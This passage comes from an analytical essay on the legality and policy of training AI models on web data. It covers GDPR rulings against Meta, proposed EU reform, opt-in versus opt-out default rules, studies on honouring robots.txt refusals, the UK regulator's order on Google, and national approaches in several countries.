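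The exception also lifts only the ban on using sensitive data, so the developer still needs a legal basis, such as legitimate interests. A public post about one's own depression is therefore not consent to training, even if the exception applies.

Under the same CJEU judgment, when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them during collection, the ban covers the whole set if it contains one sensitive item to which no exception applies. A crawl of billions of pages almost certainly contains such an item. Applied literally, the rule could make most web-scale training unlawful in Europe, which may explain why courts look for ways to limit it.

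### The Cologne decision

In April 2025, Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI models on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Users could object through an online form. The German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied for an injunction on 12 May. The law firm Freshfields (2025), which finds the resulting decision convincing, notes that Meta had also introduced technical measures to make people harder to identify.

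Cologne's Higher Regional Court refused the injunction on 23 May, four days before training was due to start. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the judges held that Meta had a legitimate interest and did not need consent. Training required large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably anonymise in full, and the judges saw no less intrusive method that would work equally well. They also took into account that Meta had informed users the year before and let them object.

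The consumer organisation also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that stops the largest platforms from combining a user's personal data across services without consent. In *Use of personal data for AI Training does not violate DMA*, Wojtas and Mecklenburg identify this as one of the core issues in the case. On a first look, the judges saw no sign that Meta was unlawfully combining data from user profiles on different services.

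heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the judges treated sensitive data in users' public posts about themselves as manifestly made public. They reasoned that an average user must know that anyone can view such posts and find them through search engines. This resembles the reasoning in the first German thumbnail ruling. But users can know that strangers can read their posts without expecting a company to train on them, so the point about search engines supports the finding that users made the data public better than it supports a finding that they expected training.

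The judges had more difficulty with people who appear in other users' posts. They thought that the ban on using sensitive data about such a person applies only after the person asks for its removal from the post or the training set, though according to heise online they were not entirely sure. The CJEU has taken a similar approach to search engines, which need not check every page in advance but must respond to requests. The comparison is imperfect because a search engine can remove a result at any time. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* argues that nobody can remove personal data from Meta's models once training has begun.

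The general balancing of interests also went against people who could neither hide a post about themselves nor object to training on it. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* explains that the judges considered the intrusion fairly minor, partly because of Meta's safeguards, and thought specific harm to these people was unlikely. That may be true of most people in most posts, but it is less reassuring for the few whose details a model memorises.

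Another objection, which Forbrukerrådet (2025) made in a letter to Meta, is that people who had shared data earlier could not have expected AI training. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, distinguished older posts from those made after mid-2024, about when Meta first announced its plans. He told the Cologne judges that using the later posts could be lawful, and Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that he remained critical after the decision. His cutoff fits the GDPR's preamble well, since someone who posted in 2012 had no notice of training. Meta's best answer is that users who received its notices could still object, which is reasonable for active users but weak for those who had stopped checking their accounts.

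The decision is also less useful to companies that scrape other people's websites. Meta had an account for each user, so it could send notices and offer a form. A company that takes a blog from Common Crawl has no relationship with the blogger, let alone the blogger's friend. It would have to pass the balancing test without the notice that helped Meta in Cologne.

### Later cases

The Cologne decision was final only for the urgent proceedings, which lasted eleven days, and the parties could still bring a full case. Before the decision, the Dutch privacy authority had questioned whether Meta's use of an opt-out was legally sound (DutchNews.nl, 2025).

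Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)* describes an Amsterdam court's ruling against Meta on 19 June 2025, in a dispute with a single user. He could use Meta's objection form only by logging in under terms that he refused to accept, so he objected by email and received an error message. The court prohibited Meta from using his data until a decision in the main proceedings, mainly because the use could not be reversed later. It also found that his conduct showed clearly enough that he did not consent. The court did not decide whether Meta needed consent, so the ruling does not contradict Cologne's. But it suggests that a company cannot always insist on its own form when someone has objected in another way.

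A complaint against Meta was still before the Irish regulator in November 2026. Tobias Judin of Norway's data protection authority said in Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026) that, as a rule of thumb, companies need users' voluntary consent to train AI on their personal data. He called Meta's reliance on an opt-out controversial, but said an opt-out may be enough if the data is less sensitive or the model serves an important purpose.

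### A reform that has not passed

EU governments want to settle the dispute in developers' favour. Their negotiating position, announced on 21 October 2026, would add a new Article 88bis to the GDPR (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), this article would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Companies already claim this basis, but the article would write it into law.

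The proposal was not law in early December 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February, after which the two institutions must negotiate.

The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the plan "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that companies would automatically have an overriding interest, even in decades-old data about people who were never their customers. On that reading, the third step of the test would largely disappear. Rudl describes the change more cautiously, noting that the existing legal basis and people's right to object would remain. noyb replies that this right applies anyway, so repeating it adds no protection.

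### How the two sets of rights compare

The table compares the EU's mining exception with the GDPR as it stands.

| | Copyright | Data protection |
|---|---|---|
| Who may object | The rightholder | Any living person whom the data identifies |
| To what | Copying the work's expression, not its facts | Using information about the person, including facts |
| How | An express reservation in an appropriate form | An objection to the company, based on the person's own situation |
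| Until when | Normally before the copying | At any time |
| Effect | The developer needs a licence | The company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue |

The right to object under the GDPR is broader in most respects. It covers facts, requires no specific technical format, and still applies after a crawler has visited. Forbrukerrådet therefore argued that Meta could not treat 27 May 2025 as a deadline for objections. According to Digi.no, Meta also accepts objections without reasons, which is more than the GDPR requires.

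The start of training may still be the practical deadline for objecting, because an objection can keep data out of the next model but is much harder to apply to a finished one. The EDPB also considers that if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation. In that case, a person may have a complaint about the training while the model stays in use.

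People who appear in other people's posts have the most difficulty keeping their data out of training. Judin points out that Meta's form covers only what a user has posted, so posts about that user remain available for training unless the people who wrote them object too. He considers it almost impossible for people to be sure that Meta isn't using their data, even after they delete their accounts. The blogger's friend has a legal right that the blogger lacks, but first has to find out that the post exists. The blogger can edit robots.txt or take down the post before the next crawl.

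## Choosing a default rule for training data

Most people whose work ends up in a training set never say anything to the developer. The legal meaning of their silence therefore decides what happens to most pages on the web. Lawmakers have four main rules to choose from:

| Rule | What silence means | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Free use | The developer may copy | Nobody, and an objection has no effect |
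| Opt-out | The developer may copy until the rightholder objects | The rightholder |
| Opt-in | The developer may not copy | The developer, who has to ask |
| Payment without consent | The developer may copy but owes money | The developer pays and the rightholder claims a share |

Only opt-in makes copying depend on the rightholder's agreement. An opt-out rule respects refusals, while free use and compulsory payment override them.

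### Making the better-informed side speak

A common way to choose a default rule is to ask what most people would have agreed to. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that lawmakers should sometimes instead choose a rule that the better-informed party dislikes, so that it has to reveal what it knows in order to escape the rule. Ayres and Gertner called this a penalty default.

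Their best-known example is an English case from 1854, *Hadley v. Baxendale*. A carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late, which kept the mill idle. The court held that the carrier did not owe the miller lost profits that it could not have foreseen. A miller with a lot at stake therefore has a reason to tell the carrier so, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

A rightholder knows whether she objects to training and what price she would accept, while the developer knows what it copies and what it will do with the copies. An opt-out rule gives the rightholder a reason to disclose what she knows, but only if she has already heard about the training. Under an opt-in rule, the developer has to describe the use to get meaningful agreement. This favours opt-in, since a publisher has almost no other way to find out what is in a training set.

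However, Ayres and Gertner were writing about people who are already making a contract. The miller and the carrier are already talking, so adding one more sentence takes little effort. A developer and a blogger have never met. If finding and asking the blogger would cost the developer more than her posts are worth to it, the developer will leave them out, and the opt-in rule will reveal no information. The argument for a penalty default is therefore much stronger for large publishers than for blogs and forums.

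### The cost of asking

Common Crawl's August 2026 archive contains 2.14 billion pages. If one person spent a minute on each page finding its owner and asking permission, the task would take more than 4,000 years. Sending one request per website would be quicker, but the permission would not cover works that the website's operator does not own.

The best argument for free use is that it avoids this cost. A university or a startup can train on the same pages as Google without a licensing department. The main weakness is how owners react when their refusals have no legal force. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman et al., 2026) describes creators who put up paywalls, take work down or use tools meant to corrupt the models that train on it. Paywalls and removals also keep out human readers, so a rule meant to keep information free could shrink the open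 web.

An opt-out rule also spares developers from asking permission, but it lets those who object say so. The case for it is strongest for orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or find. If a blogger has died and her heirs do not know that her blog exists, an opt-in rule keeps the blog out of training permanently, although perhaps nobody would object to its use. An opt-out rule lets developers use it.

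But a developer cannot distinguish the dead blogger from a living one who objects but has never heard of robots.txt. Hutiri and colleagues, who work for Sony's AI research arm, add that even a well-informed owner can't opt out everywhere, because copies of her work appear on sites she doesn't run and new AI systems keep being released.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every site that blocked AI crawlers from a large set of web pages, then searched the rest for long passages that matched *New York Times* articles. The share of documents with such a passage fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were copies on sites that had republished the newspaper's articles.

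### What honouring opt-outs costs developers

Fan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model gets worse when its developer respects refusals. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a dataset drawn from Common Crawl, and made a second version without any site whose robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from each version.

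The two models did about equally well. On ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8, and the other averaged 42.5. The first model's lead comes from a single test, and without that test it would trail by about 0.3 points. When Fan and colleagues also removed articles from 1,158 news publishers, whether or not the publishers had opted out, the average was 42.6.

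Medicine was the clearest exception. In a longer run of 1.7 trillion tokens, the researchers put opted-out medical sites back in during the last stage of training. Scores rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set of health and science facts. The same change made little difference in the shorter run. Leaving out sites that refuse may lower scores more as models improve, though two runs are too few to show it.

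These models are very small by current standards. On one of the ten tests, a broad exam with four possible answers to each question, both models scored 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores that low can't show much about what a better model would have learned from the missing pages. More sites may also have opted out since January 2025. The study is good evidence that refusals did little harm to models of this size at that time, but it doesn't establish how much they would harm the largest models.

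Three of the study's supervisors also lead Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland whose developers apply the same filter. They checked sites' current robots.txt files and applied any block to older crawls as well (Hernández-Cano et al., *Apertus*, 2025). They lost more tokens in English than in other languages. The team kept the practice for its next model, so if a page's owner opts out this year, the developers also discard copies from earlier years (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

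The developer of each new model can check a site's current signals before using an old copy of its pages. This addresses one of publishers' main complaints, that blocking Common Crawl today leaves the old archives untouched. The developer loses some text and uses some computing power, but doesn't have to negotiate.

The Apertus 1.5 team also calculated how much data a stricter rule would have removed. For MINT-1T, a dataset of images with text, removing the sites known to have opted out discarded about 2% of the data. Keeping only sites that appeared in the team's database of robots.txt files would have discarded about 96%. Most of that 96% came from sites for which the team had no record, and so no known refusal. A real opt-in rule would be stricter still, since having a robots.txt file on record is not permission. Developers can therefore honour the refusals they find without losing much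 data, at least for now, but they might lose most of it if they treated silence as refusal.

Some refusals still cannot be honored. The team noted that it could not filter by site where a dataset kept only the address of an image-hosting service, because the host does not own the images. The filter therefore does not help an illustrator whose pictures are stored on such a service.

### Opt-in and works already in a model

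Copyright is normally opt-in, so a novelist does not have to write to every printer to forbid unauthorised editions. The same rule for training data would help the illustrator, because she would no longer need to control the servers that hold her pictures. It also avoids treating silence as agreement when the silence fails Simmons's conditions for tacit consent.

Training is hard to undo, which is another reason to ask first. When Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), was writing rules for Google's use of web pages, Google said it could not feasibly remove pages from its models. The CMA accepted in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) that a publisher's opt-out need not cover content already in the models.

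The main weakness of opt-in is the burden of asking permission, which for many works means asking several people. A single song may involve singers, a songwriter, a producer and the owner of a sampled recording. Hutiri and colleagues also object that the usual form of opt-in makes an owner either accept every later use of the model or miss out altogether.

They propose checking for consent again when somebody uses the model. Rightholders would list their conditions in a consent registry, and could change them, limit them in time or withdraw them. When a user typed a request, one program would pick out any named artist or work and a second would look it up in the registry. If the registry had no entry, the system would refuse. In their example, a user asks for a version of "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. Grimes allows people to use her voice with their own original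 songs but not with other people's, so the system rejects the request and suggests a permitted one.

The proposal suits famous musicians. It gives them control over imitations of their voice and style, which copyright mostly doesn't protect, and a way to earn money from each one. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that well-known artists would benefit most. They also leave open who would run the registry and what should happen when a song's owners disagree.

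A larger problem for web publishers is that the registry only works for requests that name somebody. Nobody asks a chatbot to write in the style of an unknown blogger, although her posts may have helped teach it English. The proposal treats consent to training as a separate step, and the registry doesn't make it cheaper for a developer to obtain that consent from millions of people.

### Paying without asking

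Under the fourth rule, a developer may train on any work it can lawfully obtain, provided it pays. The best argument for this rule is that it avoids the cost of asking each author for permission but still gives authors some payment. Advocate General Szpunar suggested in *Like Company* that a fixed tariff may work better than individual deals where bargaining is expensive. Schrepel, who criticises much of his opinion, counts this among its standard economic premises.

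Collecting the money is the easier part. The law could require each developer to pay a share of its revenue to a collecting society such as GEMA. Many European countries similarly fund payments for private copying through a levy on devices and blank discs.

Dividing the money is harder. Suppose developers paid $1 billion a year, and a collecting society divided it equally among the pages in Common Crawl's August archive. Each page would earn about 47 cents, and a blogger with 200 posts would receive about $93, before the society deducted its costs. She would also have to register and prove that the posts were hers. Equal shares would pay as much for a page of spam as for a page of reporting, so the society would need some measure of quality or use.

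Developers can't reliably trace an answer back to the works behind it, which makes it hard to pay by contribution, even though that sounds fairer. Hutiri and colleagues also point out that a work's value to a model doesn't match its value to people. When Fan and colleagues removed more than a thousand news publishers from the training data, the model's scores barely changed, so a formula based on what each publisher added would pay any single newspaper almost nothing. Yet a model trained on no text would be useless, so the publishers' contributions together are worth a great deal.

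The rule's main weakness is that nobody can refuse. Some artists do not want to help build systems that compete with them, for 47 cents a page or any other price.

### When refusing AI also costs search traffic

An opt-out protects publishers only if they can bear the consequences of using it. Schrepel tests Szpunar's claim that publishers are in a strong bargaining position by comparing what each side can do without a deal, and concludes that only the chatbot companies can wait. A publisher that withdraws may lose the search engine that brings it most of its readers, while a chatbot company that loses one publisher can base its answers on another.

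His argument is persuasive for ordinary news, which many outlets report. It is weaker for a publisher with information that nobody else has, and the medical results in Fan and colleagues' study suggest that such publishers exist. The argument also applies less to AI companies whose crawlers have no link to a search engine.

Britain has gone furthest in trying to protect publishers who refuse to let AI companies use their content. On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers withhold their pages from both the training and the grounding of its AI products, inside and outside search. Google may not rank them lower in ordinary results for doing so. The order covers anyone who puts content on the web, including bloggers as well as newspapers. According to the CMA's summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google has until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months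 to offer the control page by page.

Several publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA thought this would be about as effective as better controls but cost more, partly because a second crawler would have to visit every site again. The CMA also declined to require separate choices for training and grounding, which many publishers had requested. Google had argued that publishers would take the traffic from grounding while refusing the training that makes the products possible. As a result, a publisher that wants links from Google's AI answers but objects to training may still have to accept or refuse both.

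Another gap in the order is that Google may use open-source datasets containing pages from a site that has opted out, even though it may not pay somebody else to crawl that site. The CMA reasoned that such datasets are available to everyone. That is true, but they are also how pages from opted-out sites most often reach a developer.

Even with a perfect opt-out control, publishers that refuse would risk losing readers, because Google now puts AI answers above the links. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, a publisher that stays in lets Google summarise its reporting, perhaps so well that nobody clicks, while one that opts out may disappear from the part of the page that people see first. The CMA acknowledged this concern and said it might consider further measures to secure "a fair exchange of value".

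It is uncertain how many readers websites could lose to AI. *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, surveys the evidence. One study found that Google's AI summaries cut daily traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Another found that they increased activity on Reddit. Losses seem more likely for simple factual questions than for original reporting.

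The European Commission has been investigating Google's use of publishers' content since December 2025 and has not yet reached a decision. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the five groups have since sent the Commission evidence about the launch of AI summaries in France in July. Fines can reach 10% of Google's global revenue. France's competition authority had already penalised Google in 2024, partly because publishers could not keep their articles out of its chatbot without affecting how they appeared in other Google services. That finding supports Schrepel's view of which side has more bargaining power.

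ICLE argues that competition law is the wrong tool for this. A small AI company with no market power can take just as many readers from a newspaper, and competition law would give the newspaper no remedy. ICLE would use copyright law to determine who may use the articles, and have competition authorities examine whether Google is shutting out rival AI companies. ICLE is right about small companies, so the British order cannot replace a general rule on training. But copyright's opt-out works only if publishers are free to use it, and where one company controls both search and the chatbot, someone has to protect that freedom.

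### Choices outside the EU and the United States

The EU has chosen an opt-out, and American law leaves the question to fair use. Four other countries have taken or considered quite different routes:

| Country | Rule for commercial training | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Opt-in | Current law; the government has no preferred reform |
| Japan | Free use, with a limit to protect owners' interests | Current law since 2019 |
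| India | Payment without consent | Government committee's proposal, December 2025 |
| Australia | Opt-in | Current law; the press has reported a leaked opt-out plan |

According to Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), a company in Britain needs a licence to copy protected works for commercial AI training. The government had wanted to replace this rule with an opt-out exception. Its consultation received 11,520 responses, and only 3% supported the plan, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. That figure doesn't measure public opinion, because many people sent template letters from campaigning organisations. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government dropped the plan as its preferred option, promised to gather more evidence and said it would not intervene in the licensing market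 for now.

The British report also points out that developers can avoid any national opt-in rule by training wherever the law is most permissive. British authors' right to refuse may then affect little of the training. By October the government had still not announced what it would do instead, as Caroline Dinenage, chair of the House of Commons culture committee, complained in *AI and copyright* (2026).

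Japan comes closest to free use. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act lets anyone copy a work, even for profit, for data analysis or other purposes that do not involve enjoying what the work expresses. The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. In its 2024 guidance, *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*, the Agency for Cultural Affairs took the view that an owner's stated objection does not by itself take a work outside the exception. But a company may lose the exception's protection if it bypasses a robots.txt block on a site whose owner appears to be planning to sell the material as a dataset.

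A committee appointed by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence in a working paper on generative AI and copyright, which was released for public comment. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not withhold their works. A central body would collect royalties at rates set by a government-appointed committee, and would have the hard task of deciding how to divide the money among millions of authors. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, dissented and asked for an exception that would let owners opt out.

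Australia's government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. The attorney-general said the government would instead examine whether to create a paid collective licensing system or leave licensing to voluntary deals. A year later, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported a leaked plan for an exception with an opt-out. If the government adopts it, companies that now need Australian authors' permission to copy their work for training could copy it unless the authors object.
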